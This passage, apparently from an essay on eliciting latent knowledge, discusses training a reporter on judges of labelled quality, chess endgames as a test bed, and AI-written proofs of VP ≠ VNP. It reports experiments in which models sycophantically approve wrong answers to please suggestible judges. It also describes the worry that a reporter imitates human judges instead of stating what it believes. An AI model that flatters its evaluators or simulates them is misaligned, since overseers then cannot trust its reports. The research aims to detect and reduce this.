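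Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers share the same set of variables. This assumption suits a question about who can force a win, but it leaves out the problem of translating from unfamiliar concepts.

### Telling the reporter how good its judge is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues propose a way to use unreliable judges without teaching a model to imitate them. They label each training example with a description of who is judging it and how well. After training, they tell the model that a much better judge will assess its answer.

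In one of two small experiments, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. Each problem came with a label showing how suggestible the judge was. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on the judge. When the researchers set suggestibility to zero, a value the model had never seen in training, it approved 21.6% of wrong answers. A model trained without labels approved 47.9%. Results varied widely between runs, and three of the nine runs with labels failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

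The other experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. An automated grader judged 64.8% of its answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. Before this training, the model scored 82.0%, though it refused to answer more often. The labels therefore undid only part of the harm the slanted articles caused.

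The addition experiment is easier than eliciting latent knowledge in an important way, because the model had already learned in training that some judges reward the truth. About half of the training judges offered less than 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer. When no judge can answer a question, the model has no such judges to learn from.

In chess, the labels could be ratings. Researchers would train a reporter on answers from players rated 800, 1200, 1600 and 2000, then ask it what a player who is never wrong would say. The Alignment Research Center considered a similar idea in 2022, using numbered judges of increasing quality. It objected that the model might learn how the answers for each number were produced, and then behave badly when given a number that no real judge had. Harris and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that the descriptions of the judges may be inaccurate. They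 argue that describing feedback accurately is still easier than giving perfect feedback.

The 1,000 endgames could show whether the objection holds. If asked for perfect answers, the reporter might begin to give the same answers as the engine on the 270 disputed positions, or it might only imitate a player somewhat stronger than its best judge.

### Language models that prove theorems

General language models now also know things that people do not, and they can put them into words, so a chess engine may seem a needlessly awkward choice for this test. One example is VP ≠ VNP, a statement that had gone unproved since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of it on 23 November 2026, each with a version for the proof checker Lean. The statement concerns the permanent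 of a matrix, which resembles the determinant without the minus signs. For a matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For ordinary numbers, a program can compute the determinant using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix. The proofs show that this is impossible for the permanent.

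Nobody had proved the statement before, and Lean provides ground truth that doesn't depend on the model or its readers. But a published proof is an output, like a chess move, and doesn't necessarily describe the model's internal state. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones. It can't check whether the model internally predicted that the theorem was true before it found the proof, or whether the explanation in the text describes how it found the idea.

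Unlike a chess move, a proof contains reasons anyone can check. Once mathematicians have a valid proof, they don't need a reporter to extract the model's assessment. They would need one for questions the model can assess but not settle with a proof, such as which of two unproved conjectures is more likely to be true.

Researchers could build a test from such questions by asking a language model about unproved statements, recording its answers, and waiting for proofs to show which answers were right. VP ≠ VNP would have been a poor choice because complexity theorists generally expected it to be true, so a human simulator and a direct translator would probably both have said "yes". The test needs statements that most experts are wrong about, and nobody can pick those out in advance.

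Language models' training data also includes what mathematicians think about famous conjectures, which would make human simulation easier. Christiano had the opposite concern, that the training data may contain many examples of people answering questions honestly and few of people bluffing about the same subject. Honesty might then look easier to train than it would be on questions that no human can answer. He thought a program that plays a game such as StarCraft would be a better subject if it had never been trained on text about the game.

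The researchers would also need to know what the language model believes about each conjecture, apart from what it says. Leela gives a probability of winning for every position, but a language model has no separate output for the chance that a conjecture is true. A probe could estimate this chance, but they would have to train the probe on statements whose truth is already known.
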